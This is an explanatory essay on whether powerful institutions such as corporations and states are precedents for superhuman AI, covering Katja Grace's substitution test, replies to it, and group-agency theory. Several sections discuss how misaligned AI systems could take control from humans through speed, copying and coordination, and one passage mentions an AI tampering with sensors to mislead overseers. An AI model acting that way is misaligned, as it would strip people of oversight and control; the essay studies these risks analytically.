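# Corporations, states and scientific communities as precedents for superhuman AI

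## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Corporations, states and scientific communities can do things no single person can, such as build an airliner or run a national pension system. Since the early 2010s, some writers have compared these institutions with artificial intelligence, particularly AI that would be superhuman at most intellectual work. Some infer that such AI has precedents, which people survived and kept in check. Others accept the likeness and find it frightening. Critics reply that institutions consist of humans, run at human speed and coordinate poorly internally, so their history is a poor guide to such AI.

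"Superhuman" means better than the most capable individual human at a stated task, so something can be superhuman at one task and useless at another. A pocket calculator is better than any mathematician at long division but can do almost nothing else. A large company is superhuman at manufacturing telephones but probably no better than one good writer at composing a sonnet.

### The precedent argument

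The precedent argument runs from humanity's survival alongside powerful institutions to lower concern about superhuman AI. Its users tend to leave some of the steps unstated. Written out, it goes like this:

1. Some institutions are goal-directed.
2. They exceed any individual human at many tasks.
3. Their goals differ from ours.
4. Humans have survived alongside them and constrained them.
5. So superhuman AI is not without precedent.

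An institution that fits the opening premise is a group agent, an organised collective whose behaviour is best explained by attributing beliefs and goals to the collective itself. A company that pursues the same acquisition through three changes of chief executive might be one, but a crowd leaving a stadium is not. In AI researchers' terms, the claim about differing goals is that institutions are misaligned, meaning that their goals conflict with those of their makers or of the people they affect. The claim about survival and constraint combines two things, and the first can happen without the second, since people may survive a danger that they never controlled.

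In its weak form, the argument concludes that AI is not wholly new, because people have made powerful agents before, and that the record of how those agents behaved is worth consulting. In its strong form, it concludes that AI is no more dangerous than the institutions people already live with.

One earlier case of a powerful, goal-directed agent that was not an individual human would establish the weak reading, even if that case turned out badly. Humanity's survival matters only for the strong reading, which compares amounts of danger and therefore needs a premise missing from the list: that whatever allowed people to survive and constrain institutions will also be present with AI. Suppose that companies stay within bounds partly because employees can refuse orders or talk to the police. Then the good record of companies is no guide to an agent without employees. The dispute is over whether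 AI belongs in the same reference class (the set of past cases from which one takes a frequency) as the Ford Motor Company.

Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, uses the same comparison to test the argument for expecting catastrophe from AI. She replaces "AI" with "corporation" in the argument and asks whether the conclusion is still believable.

### Three forms of superintelligence

How far institutions exceed individuals depends on the kind of superiority in question. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds in *Superintelligence* (2014), and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarizes them.

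A **speed superintelligence** does what a human mind does, but much faster. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, gives the example of a system that could program an operating system in one minute, and points out that no number of human programmers working together could do the same.

**Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller intellects working together, and adding members or organising them better makes it more powerful. The nearest existing example is a corporation that designs every part of a smartphone. Today's corporations have collective intelligence but are not collective superintelligences, because Bostrom reserved that term for systems far more powerful than any present human group.

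**Quality superintelligence** can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do, no matter how fast they work or how many of them there are. The concept is modeled on the gap between humans and other animals. AISafety.info illustrates it on a human scale with a thought experiment in which ten thousand average physicists try to invent general relativity before anyone else has, and says they would probably fail where Einstein succeeded. The example illustrates but does not prove that some problems can't be solved by adding more people of the same ability.

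Groups do well at parallel work, which splits into separate pieces that many people can do at once. They gain much less on serial work, where each step has to wait for the one before. Even a task that seems easy to share may not speed up much. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but according to *Superintelligence 5*, ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one would.

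Institutions act at the speed of the person on the spot but deliberate more slowly than any of their members. The same guide gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a branch of Target, the American retailer. An employee can step in at once, but the company's contribution was to design the procedures and incentives that put the employee there, and that may have taken months or years.

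The claim that institutions exceed individuals is true of one form of superiority, the collective form, on tasks that can be divided among many people. An AI might combine it with the other two, speed and quality. Bostrom also thought that each form could in time produce the others (he called this having the same "indirect reach"), so the three are hard to separate neatly. For example, a slow collective of humans can build a fast machine.

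### The state as an artificial man

The comparison is much older than the computer. In *Leviathan* (1651) the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes called the state "an Artificiall Man; though of greater stature and strength than the Naturall", which humans build for their own protection. Taking a watch as his model, he reasoned that if a spring can serve as a heart and wheels as joints, then things that move themselves have a kind of artificial life, and the state is the largest of them.

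The state that Hobbes describes in *Leviathan* can make things happen on a larger scale than an individual can. The Cambridge political theorist David Runciman, in *The Handover* (2023), calls this superagency, as opposed to superintelligence. Hobbes nowhere credits the state with an intelligence of its own, and he believed that groups tended to be stupider than the people in them. He published during the upheaval of the English Civil War, had seen what crowds and parliaments could do, and designed a state that would function even with a fool in charge. Runciman therefore thinks that the historian George Dyson overreached in 1997 when he read *Leviathan* as an early theory of artificial minds and found in it a distributed intelligence of the kind that computer networks would later resemble.

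That distinction weakens the precedent argument. A state can conscript a million men, which no individual can do, and still make decisions no more cleverly than its cleverest minister would. People who worry about superhuman AI worry about both its power and its intelligence, but if Runciman is right, history has many precedents for agents more powerful than any person and far fewer for agents that can out-think one.

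### Corporations as runaway machines

Most modern versions of the comparison began as complaints about business. Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, a 2013 blog post, took up a familiar scenario in which an AI is given a goal close to human welfare but not identical to it. The AI behaves well while it is weak, then pursues the goal at our expense once it is strong. The post suggested that the pursuit of profit already fits that description. In its account, firms long made money by making things people wanted, and later found that they could also reshape the world to suit themselves.

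Two science-fiction writers developed the idea in December 2017. In *Dude, you broke the future!*, the text of a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, Charlie Stross (2018) called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" and dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844, when a British statute let people register a company for a fee. He argued that a corporation has goals, outlasts its members, replaces its employees much as a body replaces cells, and can remove a chief executive who damages it. He compared corporations to the paperclip maximizer, a stock example in AI safety of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which converts everything within reach into them. A company has to bring in revenue, whatever its official purpose, or else go bust or fall to a competitor, so Stross took revenue to be the corporate equivalent of paperclips.

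He did not think that people had these machines under control. Regulators are the usual check, and he described two ways they fail. They can be captured, because an agency that oversees a complicated industry has to hire people who understand it, and most of those people come from that industry. They can also act too late. European rules on website cookie notices would have been useful in the mid-1990s but arrived in 2011, when firms already had other ways of tracking visitors. Stross concluded that such checks work poorly against corporations and would work worse against true AIs that change faster than the law. He doubted that self-directed AI was coming soon, so he worried mainly about companies. But his reasoning contradicts the strong reading of the precedent argument. He accepted that institutions are goal-directed, powerful and misaligned, but he disputed that anyone had constrained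 them well and expected the constraints to weaken as the agent gets faster.

Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, drew a different conclusion from the same comparison. He began with Elon Musk's story of an AI that sets out to pick strawberries and ends by covering the planet with strawberry fields. Chiang was puzzled that a machine clever enough to do this would never consider whether it was a good idea. He called that capacity insight, and said that corporations are machines without it that we already live among. The people in charge of them may have insight, but the market does not reward them for using it. Chiang argued that technologists fear a ruthlessly maximizing AI because they have built companies that behave that way and cannot imagine any other form of intelligence. Chiang himself worried about the concentration of power in Google, Facebook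 and Amazon.

Chiang's argument is also reassuring about AI, but it does not rest on humanity's survival. He argues that the fear of AI is a projection, and he complains that people have not tamed corporations. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) replied with a parody in which somebody announces that stars, since they run on fusion, are the real fusion power plants and that nobody will ever build one on Earth. The reply is a good one, because an existing thing that resembles a feared invention is no evidence that the invention is impossible, and may be mild evidence that the mechanism works. Tracing a belief to somebody's temperament also doesn't settle whether the belief is true. The reply does not weaken Chiang's complaint about corporations.

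### Familiar machines and their dangers

Richard Danzig's policy paper *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022) gives the most careful statement of the calmer use of the comparison. It treats all three as inventions that make up for the limits of a single mind. Each reduces the world to narrow inputs (bits for a computer, entries on a form for a bureaucracy, prices for a market) and then looks for patterns in them. Each is therefore opaque to outsiders and misses whatever the inputs leave out. The comparison makes machine intelligence look less peculiar, or "normalizes" it, as Danzig puts it. People once found bureaucracies and markets artificial and alienating too, but the feeling faded as they got used to them.

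Danzig knew that this argument addresses a worry about strangeness but not the worry about power. He drew practical lessons from the likeness, for example that overseers should treat a learning machine less like a bridge, which engineers test once and then trust, and more like a junior official, whom superiors keep on probation, audit, promote and sometimes remove. The main reason for caution, which he also gave, is that the controls on bureaucracies and markets developed alongside them over centuries, and the speed at which machine intelligence works and spreads will leave less time. Danzig holds the weak conclusion, but his point about speed is an argument against the strong one.

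Markets fit less well in this set, however. A market processes information on an enormous scale, but it is hard to identify any goal it has beyond those of its individual buyers and sellers. This matters because variations of the trio recur in other work. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, calls markets, bureaucracies and democracies "slow-AI" systems. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* groups language models with markets and state bureaucracies, as systems that reorganise information so that large numbers of people can coordinate. These may be sound descriptions of present AI, but markets do not qualify as precedents for an agent with goals of its own, because they do not meet the argument's opening premise.

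Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, holds the boldest version of the calm view. In a talk at Harvard on 19 November 2025, he said that superintelligence has been here for thousands of years, in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, all of which do things that humans cannot do on their own. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, one of his examples was kaizen, the Japanese system of continuous improvement. Factory workers who received well-chosen information about the whole production process became better at improving their own step. This is a fair example of raising a group's intelligence by organising it better.

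Whether a company like Toyota is a superintelligence depends on the definition. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes artificial superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. By that definition, a superintelligence has to be more capable than Toyota, and no human institution so far can count as a precedent. Both definitions are choices about how to use the word, but somebody who switches from Weyl's to DeepMind's halfway through an argument will wrongly conclude that people have already lived with superintelligence in DeepMind's sense, which nobody has yet encountered.

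Weyl's reassurance is also conditional. He said that digital systems become dangerous when their builders separate them from people, because they then lack the feedback that keeps a system stable. All of his examples include people, but an autonomous AI might not, which by his own account would make it dangerous.

Runciman has worked on the comparison longer than most, and presented it to AI researchers in *States, corporations, thinking machines* (Runciman, 2017), six years before his book appeared. Futurists use "the Singularity" for a coming moment when machines change what it is to be human. Runciman argues that this has happened once before, with the rise of modern states and corporations, and calls it the First Singularity. Modern states and corporations spread across the world because people could copy them, and the same blueprint worked in countries as different as Denmark and South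 Korea. In the two centuries of their dominance, economic growth took off after millennia of near stagnation, and life expectancy more than doubled. Runciman acknowledges that others credit the Industrial Revolution, capitalism or luck, and claims only that states and corporations facilitated the change.

Runciman thinks states and corporations could still destroy us, so he does not argue that because we came through the First Singularity we will come through another. He writes: "They have the power to kill us all. It hasn't happened yet". If the world ends through war or the exhaustion of its natural resources, he thinks, states and corporations will have ended it. Accepting the strong conclusion, that AI is no more dangerous than these institutions, therefore still means accepting a good deal of danger. Runciman also suspects that the two cases will not stay separate. States and corporations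 have never entirely escaped their human make-up, and he fears that thinking machines may finally allow them to.

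## Whether the case against AI would also condemn corporations

Grace (2022) began *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* by writing out the argument she would test. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.) She drew the argument mostly from conversations with people who worry about AI. The superhuman systems in it are only somewhat more capable than the best human, and she did not say at which tasks.

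### The case for catastrophe, written twice

In her summary, the case goes like this:

1. Any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed.
2. The outcomes that such systems want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they could take control of it from humans.

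People will want goal-directed systems because they are useful, and machine-learning training may produce them even when nobody intends it. According to coherence arguments, an agent with inconsistent preferences also has a reason to make itself more consistent, so a weakly goal-directed system may become strongly goal-directed.

Bad goals are likely because nobody knows how to make a machine pursue what humans want, and even a slightly wrong goal may bring the machine into conflict with people over resources. Some fatal goals look fine at first. An AI whose only aim was to maximize a company's revenue might serve the company well until it had enough influence to raise revenue in ways that harmed everybody else. Even if somebody found a safe goal, training might instil a different one. Systems with bad goals could win control quickly, by developing new technology or improving themselves,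 or slowly, by accumulating money and influence.

Grace rewrote the case against AI with "corporation" in place of "AI". In this version, corporations are likely to be goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour is useful. Nobody knows how to make a corporation want exactly what humanity wants, and the original example of a revenue maximizer applies almost unchanged. A corporation has far more intelligence than one person, so power and resources should flow to it. The same steps then lead to the conclusion that the future will very likely be bad. A few pieces don't fit, such as the remarks about machine-learning training, but Grace thought the argument worked without them.

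The part of the case against AI that concerns goals applies fairly well to corporations. Slate Star Codex gave the example of Facebook, which in a sense knows that people enjoy meaningful offline relationships, because its employees know it, but has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A superintelligence might likewise understand human values without caring about them.

Grace thought that the corporate version identifies real problems, but not ones that people generally regard as a threat to human existence. She expected critics to reply that corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in to some extent, and that corporations may also not be smart or coherent enough to destroy the world. But none of this appears in the original case against AI. Anyone who thinks that these limits have saved us from corporations has to add them to that case and then show that AI will be different.

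The corporate comparison came last in a long list of gaps, and Grace did not claim that the list showed AI was safe. She guessed that enough of the uncertainties might resolve badly to make existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but she could not see how anyone would conclude that catastrophe was overwhelmingly likely.

### What the substitution can show

An argument proves too much when the same reasoning would also establish something false. Suppose an engineer says that a bridge will collapse within ten years because it is made of steel, and steel rusts. The same reasoning applies to every steel bridge, but most last much longer, so the engineer's argument is either wrong or incomplete. The missing premise might be that nobody paints this bridge. If that is true, the bridge may well collapse within ten years.

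Grace's test works the same way. If corporations will not ruin the future, then either some claim in the case against AI is false of corporations, or the claims together don't establish the conclusion. The test can't show where the case fails. AI could still turn out to be catastrophic, but the test shows that the reasons given are not enough by themselves to condemn it, because much the same reasons could be given against corporations.

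The test is less decisive for corporations than for bridges. There are thousands of old steel bridges but only one shared history of humans and corporations, so a tolerable outcome so far counts against "very likely" without refuting it. That history is also unfinished. Someone could also accept the conclusion about corporations. A commenter on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Grace's essay, expected some people who fear AI to say that corporations scare them almost as much.

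That position has some merit, because companies build the most capable AI systems, and if AI destroys humanity, they will have played a large part. But this doesn't support the substituted argument, which was meant to condemn corporations for their own intelligence and goals rather than for building AI.

### Two replies

In October 2022 the AI safety researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein answered that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. A corporation includes only a small share of the world's people. It could become dangerous if those people coordinated extremely well, but they only partly share its aims, and it is hard to get them to work together. They argued that AI systems, by contrast, will keep improving until they can overpower everyone.

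Jenner and Treutlein's argument relies on a long series of systems, each more capable than the last, whereas Grace's summary was about a system somewhat more capable than the best human. Jenner and Treutlein expected people to keep building better systems because some aims, such as preventing all disease, are very hard to achieve, and because competition makes easy aims harder. For example, an AI that is good at placing advertisements might win an election for a party against ordinary campaigners, but the party would need a better AI if its opponents had the same one.

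This is the kind of answer Grace had asked for, because it supplies a premise missing from her summary. But the premise isn't enough on its own, because people also become more capable as AI improves. Grace had called human-level capability a moving target. She wrote that an autonomous AI artist would have been much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a human of late 2022 using the image generators then available. So Jenner and Treutlein's argument also requires autonomous AI to become much more capable than people using AI, which steady improvement doesn't guarantee. Their point about size is also weaker for states. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, another response to Grace, points out that the American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any company.

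Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, objected to the comparison more bluntly on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. *Corporations vs. superintelligences* lists how the two differ and concludes that, to the extent the differences matter, arguing from one to the other is a fallacy. He had several names for this fallacy, including the noncentral fallacy, which treats an unusual member of a category as though it were typical, and "reference class tennis", in which each side picks whichever set of past cases suits it.

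Yudkowsky called the claim that superintelligences are no more dangerous than corporations "precedented therefore harmless". Arbital's *Harmless supernova fallacy* illustrates the mistake with the argument that society should be able to regulate supernovas because it has managed to regulate thermonuclear weapons, which also produce enormous heat by fusing light elements.

The supernova example is also a proves-too-much argument, aimed at optimists. If having a precedent made a thing manageable, supernovas would be manageable. This is a good objection to the strong reading of the precedent argument, but it doesn't apply to Grace, who never concluded that AI is safe because corporations have been survivable. It also has the same limit as her test, because AI might be manageable for some reason other than having a precedent.

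The example is also persuasive partly because everybody already knows that a supernova releases vastly more energy than a bomb, so regulating a supernova sounds ridiculous. Nobody has a comparable measurement of how far AI will exceed corporations. Yudkowsky made his charge conditional on the differences he listed, so the dispute depends on whether those differences are real and whether they matter.

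### Premises that would separate AI from corporations

The case against AI would also condemn corporations unless some difference between the two helps explain why corporations have not been catastrophic. The proposed differences concern human members, speed, copying, common goals and room to grow.

The most natural distinction to draw between AI and corporations is that AI has no human members. One answer in a forum discussion titled *What's the Difference between the AI Threat and the Multinational Mega Corporation?* was that states and corporations rely on humans and have no incentive to get rid of them, whereas an advanced AI might not need them. Yudkowsky noted that even tobacco companies consist entirely of people who might balk at being turned into paperclips. This distinction supports treating AI differently only if human members have helped restrain their organizations and AI could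 operate without anyone who could refuse.

Insiders may restrain companies less than the premise suggests. *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, argues that human control of companies often fails because executives and board members are rewarded for the same thing the company pursues. But the failures it describes include addictive products and disinformation, and a manager willing to sell those may still refuse to help kill his customers and himself.

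AI differs sharply from corporations in speed, since a corporation thinks no faster than its people do. Yudkowsky argued that an AI could act before humans or corporations had time to react. It could also turn a small lead into a large one. If the leading project is two months ahead of its nearest rival when its AI starts thinking many times faster than a person, two months may be enough to leave every competitor behind. This argument depends on thinking time being what limits the growth of power. Faster thought helps less where experiments or construction set the pace, and Grace gave medicine as a field where thinking may not be the main bottleneck.

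Copying would let an AI project expand by adding computers instead of hiring and training people who must communicate in words. But the risk of a takeover depends on the total capability of all AI systems. Grace thought that if together they were slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann, they probably could not take over the world, and that if they were as capable as a million present-day civilizations, they probably could. Defenders of the copying premise therefore need to say how much computing power there will be, how much thought it will support, and how much of that thought will go toward the AI's own aims.

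Copies of an AI system do not necessarily share goals. Two copies with identical characters might have opposing goals if they worked for rival firms and each tried to make its own employer profitable. Grace described a similar possible future, in which some systems try to win an election for the Democrats and others try to maximize Walmart's profits.

The claim that corporations coordinate poorly is easier to support than the claim that AI systems would coordinate well. Commenters on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* observed that employees' incentives often clash, more so as a company grows, and that large corporate conspiracies eventually leak. Supporting the claim about AI requires showing that many systems would want the same outcome and could pursue it together without people noticing. It also requires showing that the outcome would be bad, since a million loyal copies would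 coordinate very well on doing what their owners asked.

Jenner and Treutlein's argument depends most on the premise that there is room for improvement, which Grace called headroom. Some tasks have little or none. The best humans already play perfect tic-tac-toe, and Grace estimated that forks are about 95 percent as good as they can be. She guessed that there was a lot of headroom overall, but thought the question open. Advocates of the case against AI need headroom only in the activities that decide who holds power, such as strategy, persuasion and weapons design. It helps their case that these activities are competitive, because an AI would only have to be better than its opponents. They must also show that defenders using the same technology would not keep up.

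All five premises are about capability. They would explain how an AI could do more damage than a corporation with similarly bad goals, but they don't show that its goals would be as bad as the case requires. Corporations may have been tolerable partly because, as Grace put it, their goals overlap with ours enough that many people are broadly glad to have them. The goals of an AI trained on human examples might overlap with ours at least as much. Jenner and Treutlein replied that overlap in ordinary situations is not enough, because a goal can match what people want where they can check and go badly wrong where they can't. For instance, an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to judge its work. A corporation can mislead people in the same way through its accounts, so this worry doesn't distinguish AI from corporations unless AI is better at such deception.

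### Power that comes from society

Grace doubted the original case's assumption that a system more intelligent than any individual human would also be better than humans at gaining power. She compared Alice, a genius in the Stone Age who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average 21st-century American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from knowledge, tools and forms of coordination that other people built up. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. A machine slightly cleverer than von Neumann, working alone, would probably not build better weapons than a whole society could.

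This counts against a sudden takeover by a single system just above human level. It counts much less against a takeover by a large population of systems, which could accumulate and share discoveries as a society does. Grace's best guess was that AI would easily beat humans at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating, which would leave AI systems in a stronger position than the argument about individual intelligence suggests. The point also doesn't apply to problems that depend on the single best mind. If no mathematician can solve a problem, humanity can't solve it either, so the first AI to solve it will have passed the best individual and the whole species at once.

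Society also gives corporations power through the legal rights to own property, sign contracts and sue. Grace thought that AI systems might have no such rights and that their earnings might go to human owners, which would put the AI systems at a severe disadvantage. In this respect an AI would start out weaker than a corporation, but that might change, because a company that lets an AI make its decisions also lets it use the company's property and legal standing.

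## How an organisation can have goals of its own

The first premise of the precedent argument is that some institutions are goal-directed. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defended this premise in their book *Group Agency* (2011). On their account, an agent needs states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs, states that motivate it, which serve as its desires or goals, and the ability to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals and in line with those beliefs.

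An organisation can have goals and act on them without having a brain. Microsoft keeps accounts and sales forecasts, and when the official forecast for a product drops, budgets change even if some managers disagree with the forecast. Its goal of making a profit shapes its budgets and bonus schemes. It acts through employees who sign contracts, hire people and buy other companies in its name.

Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, stresses that an agent must pursue its goals flexibly. A sunflower that follows the sun is not an agent, because it copes with only one kind of change. Strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child are not a group agent either, even if they succeed. They have no procedure for making plans, so there is no fact about what they would have done as a group if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A company has such a procedure, which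 outlasts changes of staff. Microsoft earned most of its money in the 1990s from software for personal computers and now earns a great deal from renting out computing power, and the pursuit of profit explains both.

### Whether group agents are real

A sceptic can grant all this and still call it a manner of speaking. "Microsoft wants higher profits" might be shorthand for saying that its managers, directors or shareholders want them. Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), answers with an indispensability argument:

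1. We can't make sense of how certain organised collectives behave without treating them as agents.
2. If we can't explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have provisional grounds for thinking that it really has the property.
3. So we have provisional grounds for thinking that these collectives really are agents.

People believe in gravity for the same kind of reason, and would stop believing in it if a better theory didn't need it. As evidence for the opening premise, List cites the practice of social scientists. Economists model firms as rational actors, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. He thinks a profit-maximizing firm may fit the economists' picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human being does. But the argument applies only to collectives we can't explain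 in any other way. It excludes striking workers, for example, who cooperate but remain separate agents.

List also suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence. Many philosophers of mind hold that agency depends on how a system functions and not on what it is made of, so an agent could be biological (an animal), electronic (a robot) or social (a firm). If List is right, Microsoft and an AI are literally alike in kind, but this does not establish how fast or capable either of them is.

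The philosopher Lars Moen objects in *Groups as fictional agents* (2023) that scholars who model states as agents usually don't believe that states are agents. They use the model because it is a helpful simplification. List therefore needs to show that explanations that refer only to members leave something out, and his best evidence comes from a puzzle about voting.

### Three judges and a contract

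Suppose three judges have to decide whether a builder owes a customer damages. The law says that he does if there was a valid contract and he broke it, and otherwise not. Each judge holds a perfectly consistent view:

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the builder break its terms? | Does he owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
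| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A court that adopted the majority view on every question would rule that there was a contract, that the builder broke it, and that he owes nothing. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma, and it can also arise over time. A board might accept in spring that sales will fall, agree in summer that falling sales would mean closing a factory, and refuse in autumn to close it, even though a majority backs each decision and no director contradicts himself.

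To stay consistent, the court has to override a majority of its members on at least one question. Under a premise-based procedure, the judges vote on whether there was a contract and whether the builder breached it, and the verdict follows by logic. The builder pays, although two of the three judges think he shouldn't. Under a conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on damages. The builder pays nothing, but the court can't say whether that is because there was no contract or because he kept to it. So the same judges, with the same opinions, can reach opposite verdicts under different procedures. The judges could also talk until one of them gives way, which Pettit favours.

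In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure can always deliver complete and consistent judgments while meeting three modest conditions. The procedure must accept any combination of consistent individual views, give every member equal weight, and settle each question by the members' votes on that question alone, in the same way for every question. The premise-based procedure does not meet the third condition, because it settles the question of damages by votes on other matters.

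An organisation that divides its work can reach a conclusion that nobody in it accepts. *Redundant Group Agency* (Moen, 2019) gives an abstract case that can be adapted to a company. Suppose the engineers are responsible for deciding whether a factory is unsafe, and the lawyers for deciding whether an unsafe factory would have to close. The engineers find the factory unsafe but don't think that this would require closing it. The lawyers think that it would, but privately believe the factory is safe. Everybody therefore thinks the factory should stay open, but the company combines the two official findings and closes it.

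List and Pettit argue from results like these that a group can have a mind of its own, in the modest sense that its judgments don't simply mirror those of its members. The example supports this modest claim, but an organisation can reach its own conclusions and still be bad at pursuing its goals.

### How steadily firms and governments pursue a goal

*Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2021) provides unusually good evidence on how closely a firm comes to maximizing profit. A large American airline gave the researchers its prices, sales, internal forecasts and pricing code for 300,000 flights on 470 domestic routes over two years. One of the airline's departments chooses the routes and the number of seats, another draws up a list of fares, and a third forecasts demand. A computer program combines their work and sets how many seats to sell at each fare.

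The program treats each flight separately and does not factor in competitors' prices or the fact that it will run again later. The departments also work against each other. By the forecasters' own figures, the airline would have taken in more money by raising many of the fares on the menu. The forecasters thought the resulting prices were too low, so they exaggerated their demand estimates to push prices up. A model that treated the airline as a single decision-maker setting the best possible prices overstated its revenue by 14 percent.

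The departments' goals didn't conflict, since all of them wanted profit. When the researchers simulated one department changing while the others carried on as before, profit didn't rise. These measurements come from one airline, and the 14 percent figure from only some of its routes, but job advertisements show that all the major American airlines divide the work in the same way, as do hotel chains and car-rental firms. Stross's comparison between revenue and paperclips correctly describes what such a company pursues, but a competent paperclip maximizer would not have one department falsifying figures to correct for another.

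Governments have a harder problem, because ministers often do want different things. Imagine a cabinet that can afford only one of three policies:

- The health minister prefers hospitals to warships and warships to a tax cut.
- The defence minister prefers warships to a tax cut and a tax cut to hospitals.
- The finance minister prefers a tax cut to hospitals and hospitals to warships.

A cabinet of three ministers can prefer hospitals to warships, warships to a tax cut, and a tax cut to hospitals, each by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. An agent consistently maximizes utility only if each option could be given a number so that the agent always picks the option with the highest number. This is possible for each of these ministers but not for the cabinet, because hospitals would need a higher number than warships, warships a higher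 number than a tax cut, and a tax cut a higher number than hospitals.

The cabinet's decision then depends on the order of voting. If it first chooses between hospitals and warships, hospitals win and then lose to the tax cut. If hospitals or warships are held back until the last vote instead, that option wins. An outsider who saw only the result might conclude that the government firmly wanted lower taxes, when the tax cut won only because the chairman put it last on the agenda.

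The economist Kenneth Arrow generalized this difficulty in a theorem published in 1951. When there are three or more options, any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking must break at least one of a few mild conditions, such as that no single member dictates the result. Majority voting may still give a consistent ranking if the members broadly agree, or if they can arrange the options along one scale from left to right. Shareholders who all want a return on their money are therefore likely to give a company steadier goals than voters give a government.

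The case against AI that Grace wrote out included the idea that an agent with inconsistent preferences has a reason to become more consistent, but this applies poorly to the cabinet. Whichever policy it settles on, two of the three ministers would prefer a particular alternative, so a reform that ended the circle would leave a majority with a complaint. A group can stay inconsistent for a long time because its members disagree about how to resolve the inconsistency.

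### Doubts about group agents

Moen accepts that a group's judgments can differ from its members' judgments, but denies that the group therefore controls its own judgments. People choose the procedure, decide what goes on the agenda and vote tactically. Judge B, for example, believes that there was a contract but that the builder kept to it. The premise-based procedure would make the builder pay, but Judge B can prevent this by falsely voting that there was no contract. Judge B's wishes, rather than anything about the court's "mind", would explain that verdict.

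Moen's other example is a political party deciding whether to support cuts in greenhouse-gas emissions. All the members believe that emissions cause global warming, but most oppose the cuts. To keep the party's position consistent, they vote to deny that emissions cause warming. The party now officially holds a false belief that none of its members share. Moen argues that anyone who treated the party as a rational agent forming beliefs from evidence would have predicted the opposite.

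List and Pettit knew about tactical voting. They proposed making it in members' interest to vote honestly, or persuading members to care more about the group's reasons and less about its conclusions, perhaps through the esteem of their colleagues. Moen replies that nobody knows how to do this reliably, so the theory works only for idealized people. He seems right that this problem limits what one can learn by treating groups as agents, but groups may still have goals. An observer who assumed that the party wanted to block emissions cuts would have predicted its vote correctly, and might not need to know which member lied. List also treats successful prediction as evidence of agency rather than as what makes something an agent, so on his view a group with some unreliable beliefs could still be an agent.

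Pettit can also reply that people form a group agent when their organisation would go on adjusting its plans to new circumstances even if its members changed. The members must knowingly play their parts, but they may do so only because they would starve without a job. Judge B's lie explains one verdict, but not why the court will go on deciding cases after all three judges have retired.

Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), accept for the sake of argument that groups are agents, but think it unfair to hold them responsible. They argue that members create a group to serve their own purposes, design how it makes decisions, and control everything it does, because it can act only through them. Even when the group reaches a conclusion its members reject, it does so because they set it up to work that way.

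Pettit's account of responsibility draws on the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. As List retells it, an inquiry found the ferry company sloppy at every level, yet no individual bore legal responsibility in proportion to the harm. Pettit and List would hold the company itself responsible, because blaming only individuals leaves some of the responsibility unassigned. List bases proposals about AI liability on this argument. The case shows that an organisation can fail in a way that no single person's failings account for. It is weaker evidence that the company had goals of its own, since carelessness is closer to a lack of direction than to a purpose.

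Hakli and Mäkelä's claim about control also needs qualifying. A clerk who joins a century-old bank did not choose its purpose and can't change it, so the members may control the bank together even though hardly any of them controls it individually. But Hakli and Mäkelä also note that a robot can at some point begin to act without continuous human control, whereas a human group never can, and this difference is important for the precedent argument. List similarly says that a group agent consists of people, but that people are typically only the cause of an AI.

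### Companies, states and scientific communities compared

Corporations come closest to the kind of agent that the precedent argument depends on. They have a fairly stable goal, procedures for pursuing it in new circumstances and the means to act, but the airline's fares suggest that they can fall far short of maximizing anything. States have the same kinds of procedures and means on a larger scale, but there is often less agreement about which goals they should serve.

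A dictator can settle questions that a state's ministries can't, but on Moen's account, a group that simply carries out its dictator's wishes has no real goals of its own. Such a state is a better precedent for one human being with enormous power than for an artificial agent with goals that no human holds.

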